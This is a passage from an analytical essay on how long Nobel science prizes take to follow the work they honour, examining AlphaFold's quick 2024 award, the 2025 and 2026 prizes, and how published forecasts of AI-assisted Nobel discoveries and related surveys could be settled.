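| Scientific American | prizes from 1901 to 2023 | 20 years | 21 years | 20 years |

Counting from the earliest work adds at most five years to the lag, and part of that difference arises because Polemis and Stengos leave out the slow prizes since 2008. The period covered matters more, because all three counts average over most of the prize's history and so come out about ten years below the current lag.

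Old averages for the wait are still in use. Lunnemann and Jauffred (2026), in *Women and the Nobel Prize in the sciences*, compare women's share of laureates with their share of senior university staff 15 years earlier, on the grounds that the average laureate did the work 15 years before winning. They estimate that the probability that women are not at a disadvantage in chemistry is about 5% with a lag of 10 years, 13% with 15 and 27% with 20. They did not test a lag of 30 years, which is the recent average in chemistry. Their conclusion about physics depends much less on the lag, because the probability stays below 4% at all three lags.

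The lag for a single prize can differ by decades depending on whether it is counted from a prediction or from its confirmation. In 1964 Peter Higgs and François Englert published theories of how particles acquire mass. Physicists at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, found the predicted particle, the Higgs boson, in 2012, and the two theorists won the prize in 2013. The lag is 49 years from the prediction and one year from the confirmation. The Academy's citation could support either starting date, because it describes a "theoretical discovery" that experiments had recently confirmed.

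In *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025), the philosopher of science Schindler went through the citations of the physics prizes from 1972 to 2024 and picked out 33 that honour the discovery of a new kind of thing, or of a new property of a known one. Most of the others were for instruments or for theory in general. Theorists had predicted 14 of the 33 discoveries before anyone observed them, while the other 19 were observed before physicists worked out what they were.

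When theory came first, the median wait for the prize was 52 years from the theory but only 7 from the observation. When observation came first, it was 20 years from the observation and 15.5 from the explanation. Schindler argues that the waits differ because a predicted observation leaves little to doubt, whereas physicists have to rule out other explanations for a surprising one. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz found a planet as big as Jupiter orbiting very close to a star other than the Sun. Queloz recalled in his Nobel lecture that they met "a wave of skepticism", because the accepted theory of how planets form did not allow for such an object. They won the prize in 2019.

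One line of research can produce two prizes with different lags. In 1964 James Cronin and Val Fitch observed a slight difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter, and they won 16 years later. Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa explained the difference in 1973 and won in 2008, 35 years after their explanation and 7 years after experimenters fully confirmed it.

For a forecast about AI, the choice of discovery date could also decide whether the AI made the discovery. Suppose an AI system predicts a new particle in 2027, experimenters find it in 2060 and somebody wins the prize for it in 2065. Dating the discovery to the prediction would credit the AI and give a lag of 38 years, while dating it to the observation would credit humans and give a lag of five. Whoever writes the resolution criterion has to choose between these dates beforehand.

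If an AI instead found an unexplained pattern in experimental data, the prize would probably have to wait for an explanation. Schindler found only one case among the 33 in which the Academy gave the prize before physicists correctly understood the discovery. That was the 1987 prize for materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures.

### The effects of age, sharing and theory

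Polemis and Stengos also tried to explain why some laureates wait longer than others. They ran a regression, which estimates how much the lag changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same.

Each extra year of a discoverer's age at publication shortened the wait for the prize by about four months in physics and two and a half months in chemistry, but made practically no difference in medicine. Theoretical work took about 4 years longer to win in physics and 5.3 years longer in chemistry, according to the study's results table (its text swaps the two figures). The study found no clear effect of theory in medicine.

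The evidence on whether sharing a prize means a longer wait is contradictory. Polemis and Stengos found that each additional laureate lengthened the wait by about 2.2 years in chemistry and 1.7 in medicine, with no reliable effect in physics. But among chemistry laureates since 1945, those who shared a prize waited about 31% less than those who won alone, after allowing for citations and several other characteristics. Expecting a prize to have three winners is therefore not a good reason to adjust a forecast.

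The sizes of these effects are also doubtful. In the separate model for physics, being a man lengthens the wait by more than 16 years, which is hard to believe. The cause is probably technical. Polemis and Stengos report no constant term for that model, and 97.5% of the laureates in the whole sample are men, so the term for men may be acting as the constant. The effects of age, sharing and theory do appear in models that have a constant and cover all three fields together. Those models also have a negative time trend, which would suggest that waits are getting shorter, but the trend means little alone because the models include separate time terms that could absorb the growth in waits.

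Polemis and Stengos conclude that the committees favour older nominees. Committee members might well hurry to honour a 75-year-old, since they cannot give the prize to someone who has died. But late discoverers could show shorter waits even if the committees never hurried. Someone who makes a discovery at 65 and would have won 35 years later will almost certainly die first, so the late discoverers in the data are the ones who won quickly. The average laureate in this sample did the work at 39 and won at about 56, so death may not have excluded very many scientists. It probably excludes more now that the wait is close to thirty years.

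An AI system has no age to put into this regression, so only the ages of the people whom the committee might name could matter. If the committee hurries for older nominees, the estimate for physics implies that a discovery by a 60-year-old working with an AI would win about eight years sooner than an equally good one by a 35-year-old. A young team at an AI company would give the committee no such reason to hurry, unless an older scientist who had confirmed the result also had a claim. If the pattern comes only from deaths, the collaborators' ages would affect whether anyone was still alive to receive the prize, but not when the committee was ready to give it.

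### Why the lag has grown

Becattini and colleagues suspect that science, and physics in particular, now produces fewer groundbreaking discoveries, so the committees have to look further back for worthy ones. The lag has grown faster in physics than in medicine, and they argue that changes in the number of scientists, their training and their life expectancy cannot explain this difference, because those changes were similar in every field.

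Chance could account for a good part of that difference, since the growth rates were 0.012 and 0.008, with margins of error of 0.002 and 0.001. The average has also risen by the same amount in both fields since the 1950s, 16 years.

The opposite explanation is that there are now too many worthy discoveries to honour without a delay. A committee can honour at most two works a year, and usually honours one. Yian Yin, a computational social scientist at Cornell University, mentioned both explanations to Scientific American.

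A rough calculation shows how large the surplus would have to be. Schindler counts 71 separately cited achievements in 53 years of physics prizes, or 1.34 a year. If the committee had kept to this rate since the 1950s and honoured discoveries strictly in the order they were made, it would have honoured about 80 in 60 years. The lag grew by 16 years over that time, so those 80 would have come from only 44 years of research, or about 1.8 worthy discoveries a year.

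So physicists would only have had to make about four worthy discoveries for every three that the committee honoured. That small surplus would account for all the growth in physics since the 1950s.

One reason Becattini and colleagues reject the backlog explanation is that some recent discoveries won quickly, such as graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. But quick prizes count against a backlog only if the committee takes discoveries in order. If it lets an outstanding discovery jump ahead, the others wait longer, and the result is a few quick prizes among many slow ones, much like the physics prizes since 1985.

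They also argue that if breakthroughs were as frequent as before, so would be the truly exceptional ones, and they do not see enough of these in recent times. But exceptional discoveries are so rare that chance matters a great deal. If a field makes four in an average half-century, and they occur independently, the probability that it makes one or none in a given half-century is

e^(−4) × (1 + 4) ≈ 0.09.

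The standard is also unclear. Becattini and colleagues first wrote of "relativity-like hits", but the version in Physics Today gives high-temperature superconductivity as its example, which is a much lower standard. The detection of gravitational waves in 2015 would surely meet it.

The places that committees leave empty are better evidence against a backlog. By Schindler's count, the physics committee honoured two works in only 18 of 53 years, and in 2026 Francis Halzen won alone. A committee with a long queue would probably fill its places. The limit of three people explains some of the years with only one work, because a discovery with three leaders leaves no room for a second, but it cannot explain the 2026 prize.

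Other evidence supports the idea that a backlog lengthens waits. The economics prize began with decades of unrewarded work to choose from, and its laureates had long waits from the start. In physics and chemistry, waits have tended to be longer when each field's main American professional society was gaining members faster. However, more scientists do not necessarily make more great discoveries, and economic theories may take longer to test.

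Slower confirmation explains some very long waits, such as the one for the Higgs boson, better than it explains the trend toward longer waits. In Schindler's list of physics prizes, predicted discoveries account for 7 of the 9 relevant cases since 2006, up from 7 of 24 between 1972 and 2005. But in 9 of the 14 predicted cases only the experimenters won, usually for recent work. If researchers date the discovery by the laureates' publications, more prizes of this kind should shorten the average lag.

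Confirming a discovery can also mean waiting to see whether it leads to further work. Polemis and Stengos quote Sven Lidin, the former chair of the chemistry committee, as saying that a discovery that opens up a new area typically needs about two decades to mature before it wins a prize. This explains a long lag well, but it explains why the lag has grown only if committees have become more cautious or discoveries now take longer to prove their worth. None of these studies measures whether either has happened.

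Longer lives make long waits possible. Francis Peyton Rous won in 1966, more than half a century after discovering that a virus can cause cancer, according to Chemistry World's *We’ve looked at over 100 years of data*. Henri Kagan won in 2026 at 95, and Long (2026), in *The 2026 Nobel Prize Winners Played a Very Long Game*, counts nine people aged 70 or older among that year's ten winners in all fields. When more candidates survive into their eighties and nineties, fewer die before they can win, and each one who wins takes a place from somebody with newer work. Longer lives therefore probably add to a backlog, but they would have little effect if the committees had enough places for every deserving candidate.

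These figures fit a modest backlog, made worse by longer lives, better than they fit a shortage of breakthroughs, although the empty places make a severe backlog unlikely. If there is a backlog, a surge of AI-assisted discoveries would lengthen it, and all but the most outstanding would wait even longer than today's laureates did. If there is instead a shortage, as Becattini and colleagues argue, the committees would welcome the new discoveries, and the lag would shrink.

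## Quick and slow awards, and who was named

The wait for a Nobel Prize averages nearly thirty years, but some prizes came within a year or two of the work and others took half a century. On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences honoured 1980s research on neural networks. The next day it honoured AlphaFold, a neural network that Google DeepMind had described in a paper three years earlier.

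### AlphaFold and the 2024 chemistry prize

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that determines what the protein does. Christian Anfinsen shared the 1972 chemistry prize for showing that the order of the amino acids determines the shape. Chemists then wanted to compute the shape from the order, which would spare them months or years of laboratory work on each protein. They could not try every possible shape, because a chain of 100 amino acids has on the order of 10⁴⁷ of them, according to the chemistry committee's background essay, *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024).

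Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers give each team the sequences of about 100 proteins whose measured shapes are not yet public, and independent scientists compare the predictions with the measurements. The main score is the percentage of amino acids that a team places within a set distance of their measured positions, averaged over several distances. A prediction that scores about 90 is as accurate as an experiment, since experiments have errors too.

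Up to 2016, the best teams averaged less than 40 on the hardest proteins. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached about 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached about 90 in 2020.

AlphaFold2 compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network passes information back and forth between this comparison and a table of all pairs of amino acids, then places the atoms in space. It repeats this process several times to refine the result. DeepMind trained it on protein shapes that laboratories had already measured.

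CASP, the contest's organiser, announced the result on 30 November 2020 in *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). Jumper, Evans and colleagues published the method on 15 July 2021 in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). The award lag is therefore three years and three months from the paper, or three years and ten months from the announcement. Grove gives two years from AlphaFold's launch to the prize, which matches neither date. It roughly matches July 2022, when, according to a later note on Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the company released predicted shapes for nearly all known proteins.

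The statutes require publication, so AlphaFold2's first realistic chance was the 2022 prize. Either nobody nominated it in time for the 2022 or 2023 prize, or the Academy chose other work both times.

The award still came sooner than David Pendlebury of the analytics company Clarivate expected. A few days earlier, he had said that it would be out of character for the Nobel jury to honour work so soon after publication, according to The Star's *Will AI one day win a Nobel Prize?*. His doubt was reasonable, because fewer than one in five chemistry prizes since 1985 had come within ten years of the discovery. Clarivate nonetheless had Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, whose paper already had thousands of citations, among its top picks. Pendlebury was also sure that research "somehow assisted by computation" would win within the next decade, and such research did so that week.

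The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of the prize to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design" and the other half jointly to Hassabis and Jumper "for protein structure prediction" (*They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures*, 2024). Baker works on the reverse problem, finding a sequence that will fold into a chosen shape. In 2003 his group made Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a shape and a sequence unlike any known in nature.

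The lag is therefore 21 years for Baker's half of the 2024 chemistry prize and three years for the DeepMind half. The average lag for the prize is 12 years across the two works, or nine years across the three laureates.

The paper by Jumper and colleagues has 34 authors and lists 19 of them as equal contributors. Baker had one of the prize's three places, so the Academy could name only two of the 19. It chose the two who had led the team, who are also the paper's corresponding authors, the contacts for readers' questions.

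The citation doesn't mention AI. The committee's background essay calls AlphaFold2 "the first real scientific breakthrough of artificial intelligence", but in the same sentence credits Jumper, Hassabis and their coworkers with "an ingenious piece of neural network engineering". AlphaFold would fail a resolution criterion for an AI-assisted prize that accepts only the citation as evidence. It would probably pass if the essay also counted, although the organiser would still have to decide whether the discovery was the method, which people invented, or the shapes of some 200 million proteins, which the network worked out.

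Inga Strumke, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, doubts that the predicted shapes add to scientific understanding. She told the news agency AFP that they are "extremely useful" but "don't teach us anything about microbiology", because the network cannot explain why its answers are correct. The committee's essay addresses a related objection, that AlphaFold2 merely recognises patterns. The committee argues that proteins have far too many possible shapes for the network to match them against the known ones, so the network has probably learned something about the forces between atoms. Even if it has, chemists cannot read that knowledge directly, as they could a theory.

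### The neural-network research behind AlphaFold

John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 physics prize for discoveries and inventions that made machine learning with neural networks possible. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) says Hopfield created a network that can store and reconstruct patterns, and Hinton invented a method that finds properties in data by itself. ScienceBlog's *Physics Pioneers Awarded Nobel Prize for Machine Learning Breakthroughs* (2024) dates their work to the 1980s, about four decades before the prize.

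In *AI was central to two of 2024's Nobel prize categories*, Cristianini (2024) draws "a direct line" from backpropagation, a way of training neural networks that Hinton helped to invent, to AlphaFold2. The Academy therefore honoured a tool after about forty years and one of its applications after three. Few people in the 1980s could have known how useful neural networks would become, and AlphaFold helped to show it. The statutes' exception for older work covers such cases.

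Cristianini also doubts that backpropagation has much to do with physics, and notes that several other researchers claim to have invented it. The physics prize is easier for a forecaster to classify than the AlphaFold prize. Hopfield and Hinton helped make AI possible, but no AI system did a substantial part of their work, so their prize was not AI-assisted.

### The prizes of 2025 and 2026

The Academy and Karolinska Institutet have since given six more science prizes, and none has come within ten years of the work.

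| Prize | Laureates | Work | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics 2025 | John Clarke, Michel Devoret, John Martinis | quantum effects in an electric circuit, 1984–85 | 40 years |
| Chemistry 2025 | Susumu Kitagawa, Richard Robson, Omar Yaghi | metal-organic frameworks, 1989–99 | 26 to 36 years |
| Medicine 2025 | Mary Brunkow, Fred Ramsdell, Shimon Sakaguchi | cells that stop the immune system attacking the body, 1995–2001 | 24 to 30 years |
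| Physics 2026 | Francis Halzen | neutrinos from outside the solar system, 2013 | 13 years |
| Chemistry 2026 | Henri Kagan, Kenso Soai | reactions that favour one mirror image of a molecule, 1986–2003 | 23 to 40 years |
| Medicine 2026 | Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann, Georg Nagel | optogenetics, first papers 2002–03 | 23 or 24 years |

Clarke told reporters that the discovery behind the 2025 physics prize "in some ways is the basis of quantum computing", according to WBHM's *The Nobel Prize for physics is awarded for discoveries*. Like Hopfield and Hinton, these three laureates had to wait for the prize while others developed a technology from their work.

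Optogenetics is a way of switching nerve cells on and off with light. Francis Crick wrote in 1979 that neuroscientists needed to control one type of nerve cell without affecting the others, and later suggested using light, though he thought the idea "rather far-fetched". Hegemann was meanwhile studying how a single-celled alga swims towards light. He suspected that one protein both detected the light and let electric charge into the cell, but he couldn't isolate it. When gene sequences from the alga became available around 2001, he took two candidate genes to Nagel, who put them into frog eggs and found that shining light on the eggs produced a current. *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries* (Shoba, 2026) dates their papers on the two proteins to 2002 and 2003.

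Deisseroth then turned the protein into a switch for nerve cells, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Nobel Prizes Honor Pioneering Scientific Achievements* (2026). The three places went to two people who had found the protein and to Deisseroth, who had made it useful to neuroscientists. Karolinska did not name Ernst Bamberg, who had spent years studying similar proteins with Nagel.

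Shoba writes that all three of the 2026 prizes took two to four decades to arrive. That is true of Halzen's only when counting from his 1988 proposal. The team reported the neutrinos in 2013 without knowing where they came from. It has since found evidence that some come from two distant galaxies, and in 2023 it announced neutrinos from the Milky Way. According to IceCube (2026), the collaboration has 450 scientists at 58 institutions in 14 countries. Halzen, the sole laureate, called it a relief to "finally deliver the recognition that this great collaboration deserves".

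Kagan and Soai worked on a puzzle about molecules that come in two mirror-image forms. Living things use only one form of each amino acid, but ordinary chemical reactions make equal amounts of both. In 1986 Kagan found a way to get a larger excess of one form than chemists had thought possible. In 1995 Soai designed a reaction that could potentially produce a single form, and in 2003 presented one that did. The chair of the chemistry committee called the puzzle "over a century old", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences.

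### Older extremes

In June 1956, Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang submitted a paper pointing out that nobody had tested whether the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, treats left and right alike. Their colleague Chien-Shiung Wu ran an experiment and found over Christmas that it does not. Lee and Yang won the Nobel Prize in October 1957, about sixteen months after submitting the paper. Yunjie Yang's *Time lag between the experimental discovery and the conferral of the prize* ranks the wait from Wu's experiment to the prize as the shortest.

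The other result was the first detection of neutrinos, by Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines. Reines won in 1995, 39 years later, after Cowan had died. Prizes for other neutrino discoveries have also been slow, and the shortest wait Yang found was almost 15 years. Halzen's 13 years are therefore quick for neutrinos, though most prizes for discovering other new particles came within five years.

The Academy honoured the theorists who had asked the question and left out Wu, the experimenter who answered it. Since 1972 it has usually done the reverse with predicted discoveries. If an AI system proposes an idea and human experimenters confirm it, the committee could cite precedents for rewarding either contribution. Rewarding the experimenters would be easiest, since the AI is ineligible.

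Three leaders of LIGO won the Nobel Prize in October 2017, twenty months after the team announced its detection of gravitational waves. Peyton Rous reported in 1911 that a virus could cause tumours in chickens, but he waited 55 years for his prize because most scientists doubted that the finding had much to do with human cancer.

The discovery behind two of the main Covid-19 vaccines became urgent long after it was published. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that a small chemical change to messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, stops it from provoking a harmful immune reaction. Regulators first authorised the two vaccines, which used this change, in December 2020. Karikó and Weissman won the medicine prize in October 2023, 18 years after their paper but less than three years after the vaccines were first authorised.

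### What the quick awards had in common

The prize for AlphaFold2 might have come quickly because it solved a fifty-year-old problem, independent scientists confirmed its accuracy before the paper appeared, and other researchers could use it immediately.

The age of the problem seems to matter least. Soai solved a puzzle more than a century old and waited 23 years, while the puzzle that led Lee and Yang to their paper was only a few years old. An old problem does help in that nominators don't need to be told why the answer is important.

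A discovery doesn't need an immediate practical use to win either, at least in physics. The weak force and gravitational wave results had none when their discoverers won. Practical use probably counts for more in medicine and chemistry. Karikó and Weissman's chemical change to mRNA was in billions of vaccine doses before they won, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted that more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold2.

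All the quick awards followed quick confirmation. Wu tested Lee and Yang's idea in about six months. LIGO recorded its first signal with two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart, and the signal matched a prediction Einstein had made a century earlier. Rous had no such confirmation for decades. But quick confirmation does not guarantee a quick award. Cowan and Reines detected a particle that theorists had predicted 26 years earlier, and Reines still waited until 1995 for his prize.

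One could also measure the wait from when serious doubt about a discovery or its importance ended. It is then about three years for Karikó and Weissman, one for the Higgs boson and at most four for AlphaFold2. On this view a committee can act fast, and most of the lag is the time it takes to find out how important a discovery is. But people already know which discoveries won when they choose the date that doubt ended. Many neuroscientists were already using optogenetics in 2012, and the wait for a prize lasted another 14 years.

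### Yaghi's argument that AI will not shorten the wait

In July 2026, Yaghi said he doubted that AI would do much to speed up the prize. Scientists win for opening a door to something that could benefit humankind, he argued, and it takes time to develop an invention until its usefulness is clear. AI might find the invention much sooner, but society would still have to find out whether it was useful.

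Yaghi's own laboratory is an example. He told an audience of scientists that a research team used to need three to ten years to create a particular crystal that could absorb carbon directly from the air. His group described its chemistry to ChatGPT in a page and a half and tried the suggestions. Most were obvious, but a few would never have occurred to the chemists, and after three rounds of experiments over two weeks they had a better-ordered crystal than any previously reported. Before such a crystal could deserve a Nobel Prize, somebody would have to manufacture it cheaply and show that it keeps working outdoors for years, and ChatGPT's suggestions do not shorten that test.

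Yaghi also expects useful new materials to become common. Until now, he told Grove, chemists have worked "in a world of scarcity", where one material with a remarkable property could start a field and win a prize. If AI produces such materials in large numbers, each will stand out less, and he thinks the prizes will go to people who choose well among them and use them to change society. An ordinary good discovery would then wait longer for a prize or never win one.

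AlphaFold2 fits the first half of Yaghi's argument, though it looks like a counterexample because it answered a fifty-year-old question and won in about three years. The Academy honoured it only after a great many people had used it, and gave the number of users in its press release.

AlphaFold2 shows that a discovery can be proved useful quickly. DeepMind published the program's code, so other scientists could test it, and its free databases gave them predicted shapes for most known proteins "almost overnight", in the words of the committee's essay. Biologists could use these predictions without building a factory or waiting for a clinical trial.

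So Yaghi's argument is sound for materials, medicines and anything else that people have to make and test. It is much weaker for software and for predictions that scientists can check against existing measurements. A forecaster who expects an AI to discover a drug should not use AlphaFold's lag as a guide.

Automation could weaken the argument further. Michael Levitt, who shared the chemistry prize in 2013, told Grove that in less than ten years robots will carry out all experiments. Laboratories could then confirm an AI's proposals about as quickly as it made them. But a drug meant to prevent dementia in old age would still need years of trials.

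### Discoveries that no human asked for

People remember AlphaFold, Rous and the fall of left-right symmetry partly because the waits were extremely short or long. AlphaFold proves that a committee can honour an AI-assisted discovery within about three years, but these cases can't show how often it will. That would require a list of comparable discoveries that have not won, which nobody has. AlphaFold is also the only strong candidate for an AI-assisted prize so far, and any prize already given for work that depends on such new technology must have come quickly.

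No AI chose the question in any of these cases. Chemists had posed AlphaFold's problem before Hassabis was born, laboratories had spent decades measuring the roughly 200,000 protein shapes in the public database, and the CASP organisers had prepared the test. In its essay, the committee acknowledges that the breakthrough would have been impossible without those measurements.

Ross King's robot Adam had more independence but much less success. King and colleagues reported in 2009 that Adam had formed its own hypotheses about yeast, designed experiments to test them and programmed laboratory robots to carry them out. It found previously unknown gene functions. However, its creators had told it to study yeast, and they described its discoveries as "modest" but "not trivial".

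An AI that chose its own question would lack much of what helped the work on AlphaFold2 win a prize quickly. There might be no contest to test the answer, no database to check it against and no nominators who already cared about the problem. The AI's creators would have to persuade other scientists that the question was worth asking, as Rous had to, and a prize for the discovery could take as long as his did.

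## The forecasts on record and how each could be settled

People have forecast dates for an AI Nobel ranging from April 2027 to 2075. Part of the gap would remain even if they agreed on how fast AI will improve, because some are forecasting a prize, some a discovery and some only an ability.

### Five forecasts by individuals

| Forecaster and date | Wording | Reading | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
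| Hiroaki Kitano, 2016 | a Nobel-worthy breakthrough by 2050, "without human intervention" | Nobel-level discovery | experts agree by the end of 2050 that an AI has made one alone | they find none |
| Jack Clark, 2025 | "intellectual capabilities that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners" in late 2026 or early 2027 | capability | a system matches laureates on an agreed test by spring 2027 | no system does |
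| Ross King, October 2025 | "The question is if it will take 50 years or 10" | capability | a system is good enough to win by 2075 | none is |
| Sam Rodriques, October 2025 | a discovery worthy of a Nobel "by 2030 at the latest" | Nobel-level discovery | experts judge that an AI made one by the end of 2030 | they find none |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | in April 2027, humans and an AI "make a discovery that will subsequently get a Nobel Prize" | AI-assisted prize | a discovery from that month wins, and an AI did a substantial part of the work | everyone who could share the prize dies first |

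Scientific American quotes or paraphrases Kitano, King and Rodriques. Clark's 2025 answer to Politico comes secondhand from Willison, and the wording of the 2026 forecast comes from Clark's own text of a lecture in Oxford. Of the five forecasts, only the one in that lecture can come true only if a Nobel Prize is awarded.

By saying "at the latest", Rodriques left little room for a later date. He thinks the most promising areas are materials science and the treatment of diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. If Omar Yaghi is right, it takes years in these areas to find out whether a discovery is useful. If an AI designed a drug in 2029 that appeared to stop Alzheimer's in mice, nobody would know by the end of 2030 whether it worked in people. A fair organiser would have to wait for the trials before ruling on the forecast, even though its deadline had passed.

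Other researchers told Scientific American they doubted such forecasts. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, regards talk of Nobel-worthy discoveries without human scientists as hype. He argues that AI systems know the world only through their data, so they will struggle to ask fresh questions. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California thinks an AI scientist would need to examine and adjust its own reasoning. She expects Nobel-worthy discoveries to remain distant if language models keep drawing attention away from research on that ability.

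Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues tested 57 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The agents completed about 70% of specific scientific tasks, but only 1% of projects that ran from an idea through an experiment to a full report.

The 1% is less discouraging than it looks, because success on whole projects can rise quickly once the single steps become reliable. If a project has *n* steps, each with a 70% chance of success, and one failure ruins the whole project, the chance of finishing is 0.7ⁿ, which falls to 1% at about 13 steps. With a 95% chance at each step, an agent would finish the same 13 steps about half the time. In real projects, an agent can also go back and correct a mistake, so one failure doesn't always ruin the whole project.

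Agents have improved a great deal since then. In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026). This is strong evidence that agents can now finish very long projects, at least in mathematics, which requires no laboratory work. It is a weaker answer to Kambhampati, because mathematicians had posed the question long before.

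King's forecast would take the longest of the five to disprove. His two figures run from 2035 to 2075, so it could not be proved wrong for another 49 years. He also sees obstacles, and said that today's language models do not know that what they are doing is science.

Kitano's date of 2050 falls within King's range, but it is a target. If no system meets it, the challenge will have failed, but Kitano will not have made a false prediction. The standard for autonomy also depends on the wording. Scientific American describes a system that works "without human intervention", but quotes the challenge itself as asking for research performed "fully or highly autonomously". A system that needed a technician to refill its chemicals might pass under the second wording but fail under the first.

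Besides comparing the systems' intellect with that of Nobel winners, Clark said in 2025 that they would be able to use all kinds of computer interfaces, reason by themselves about complex tasks for extended periods, and operate drones or robots. These abilities are easier to test than intellect, but an organiser would need to know whether a system with the intellect but poor control of robots would count. Clark introduced the forecast with "We have this notion that", which sounds like a shared working assumption at Anthropic rather than a firm personal prediction. Willison, who posted the answer, usually ignores such statements from AI companies because they are raising money and trying to influence policy, but takes Clark more seriously than most because of Clark's newsletter.

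The 2026 forecast is more precise than it may have been meant to be. Clark wrote "In April 2027", not "by April 2027", and the difference is large. Suppose that AI-assisted discoveries that will one day win a Nobel arrive at random, at an average rate of one a year. The probability of at least one within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*t*)

For a single month, *t* is 1/12 and the probability is 8%. For the whole period from the lecture on 20 May 2026 to the end of April 2027, the probability is 61%. Clark probably used the month as a rough marker, since every prediction in the lecture has one, but anyone who scores the forecast will have to choose between the single month and the whole period.

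They will also have to decide what it means to "make" a discovery in April. A company might find something that month, check it over the summer and publish it in December. CASP announced AlphaFold2's result more than seven months before the paper appeared. Going by publication date would be simpler, but would exclude a discovery made in April and published later.

The lecture also contains predictions that are easier to check. Clark expects companies that run autonomously to have revenues of tens of millions of dollars in November 2027, and their accounts could show whether they do. Clark also predicted that by last month AI systems would be good enough at biology to be "highly relevant" both to advancing science and to the risk of bioweapons, but gave no measure of relevance, so people can still argue about whether this came true.

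### Clark's forecast in the headlines

Two days after the lecture, TechCentral.ie ran the headline *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026), which replaced Clark's "will subsequently get" with "worthy of". This changes the forecast from an AI-assisted prize to a Nobel-level discovery, which a panel of experts could confirm without any prize. The word "possible" also weakens the forecast, although the article reports a prediction that the breakthrough will happen within a year.

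Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Will Help Make a Nobel Prize-Winning Discovery Within a Year*, which credits The Guardian, is closer to what Clark said. Clark gave a date only for the discovery, but the headline puts "Prize-Winning" so close to "Within a Year" that a reader glancing at it could easily conclude that the prize will come within the year too.

The forecast has already failed if it is remembered as "AI will win a Nobel within a year." The only Nobel announcements between May 2026 and May 2027 were in October 2026, and nominations for those prizes had closed almost four months before Clark spoke. The science prizes went to work from 2013 or earlier. But the month Clark named has not begun, so his actual forecast can't yet be counted as wrong.

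Both outlets also widened the window for the discovery from one month to a year. On the assumptions above, this makes the forecast far more likely to come true. Their version is therefore more cautious than Clark's claim, although a hasty reader would think it bolder because it seems to bring the prize forward.

### What the surveys asked

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports survey results in which 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This expectation is about capability, so it could prove correct even if AI had not yet made such a discovery by then.

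A summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method in detail. The researchers listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled expert. The question covered only technical feasibility, not whether companies would use the AI.

"As well as a skilled expert" is an odd standard for this task because most skilled scientists never make a Nobel-level discovery, whereas a skilled expert can reliably write a good email. One respondent might imagine an AI as good as an ordinary professor, with the same small chance of a great result, while another imagines an AI that makes great discoveries on request. The percentages don't show how many respondents held each interpretation.

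The two samples also differ in ways that affect the comparison:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 11–23 August | 9–12 August |
| Respondents | 10,980 | 1,334 |
| Recruitment | the polling company Morning Consult's online panel, which people join voluntarily | internal company poll |
| Weighting | to match the US adult population | none |
| Future date | half got questions about 2027, half about 2030 | 2030 |
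| "Don't know" | available, then excluded | unavailable, but staff could skip questions |

Between 12% and 21% of the adults chose "don't know", depending on the question. Including them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34% of all adults. The 91% may also need correcting. In the lecture, Clark described Anthropic as a company of about 4,000 people, so only around a third of the staff took part. Those with strong expectations may have been keener to answer.

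Both percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every employee thought a capable AI by 2030 was 60% likely, all of them could answer yes, and the survey would show 100%. The 91% therefore shows that few of the staff who answered were doubters, but it doesn't measure how sure the others were.

Anthropic's staff use the newest AI systems every day, which should help them judge the technology. They also chose to work for a company that expects rapid progress, and they probably have a financial stake in it. The two groups agreed fairly closely about what AI can already do, so any advantage the employees have is in predicting where the technology is heading, and the survey can't distinguish that from optimism.

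Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions between 17 and 24 September. The share who expected a Nobel-level capability by 2030 had risen to 44%, the largest change on any question. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, given the size of the samples. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution between the two polls, which may have led some people to change their minds, but the pollsters did not ask about it.

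If an AI makes an undisputed Nobel-level discovery before the end of 2030, the 91% who answered yes will have been right. If it does not, they could still say that AI had the ability but lacked a laboratory, or that nobody had yet recognised what it found. Unless Anthropic names a test, it would therefore be hard to show that they were wrong.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's nearest question

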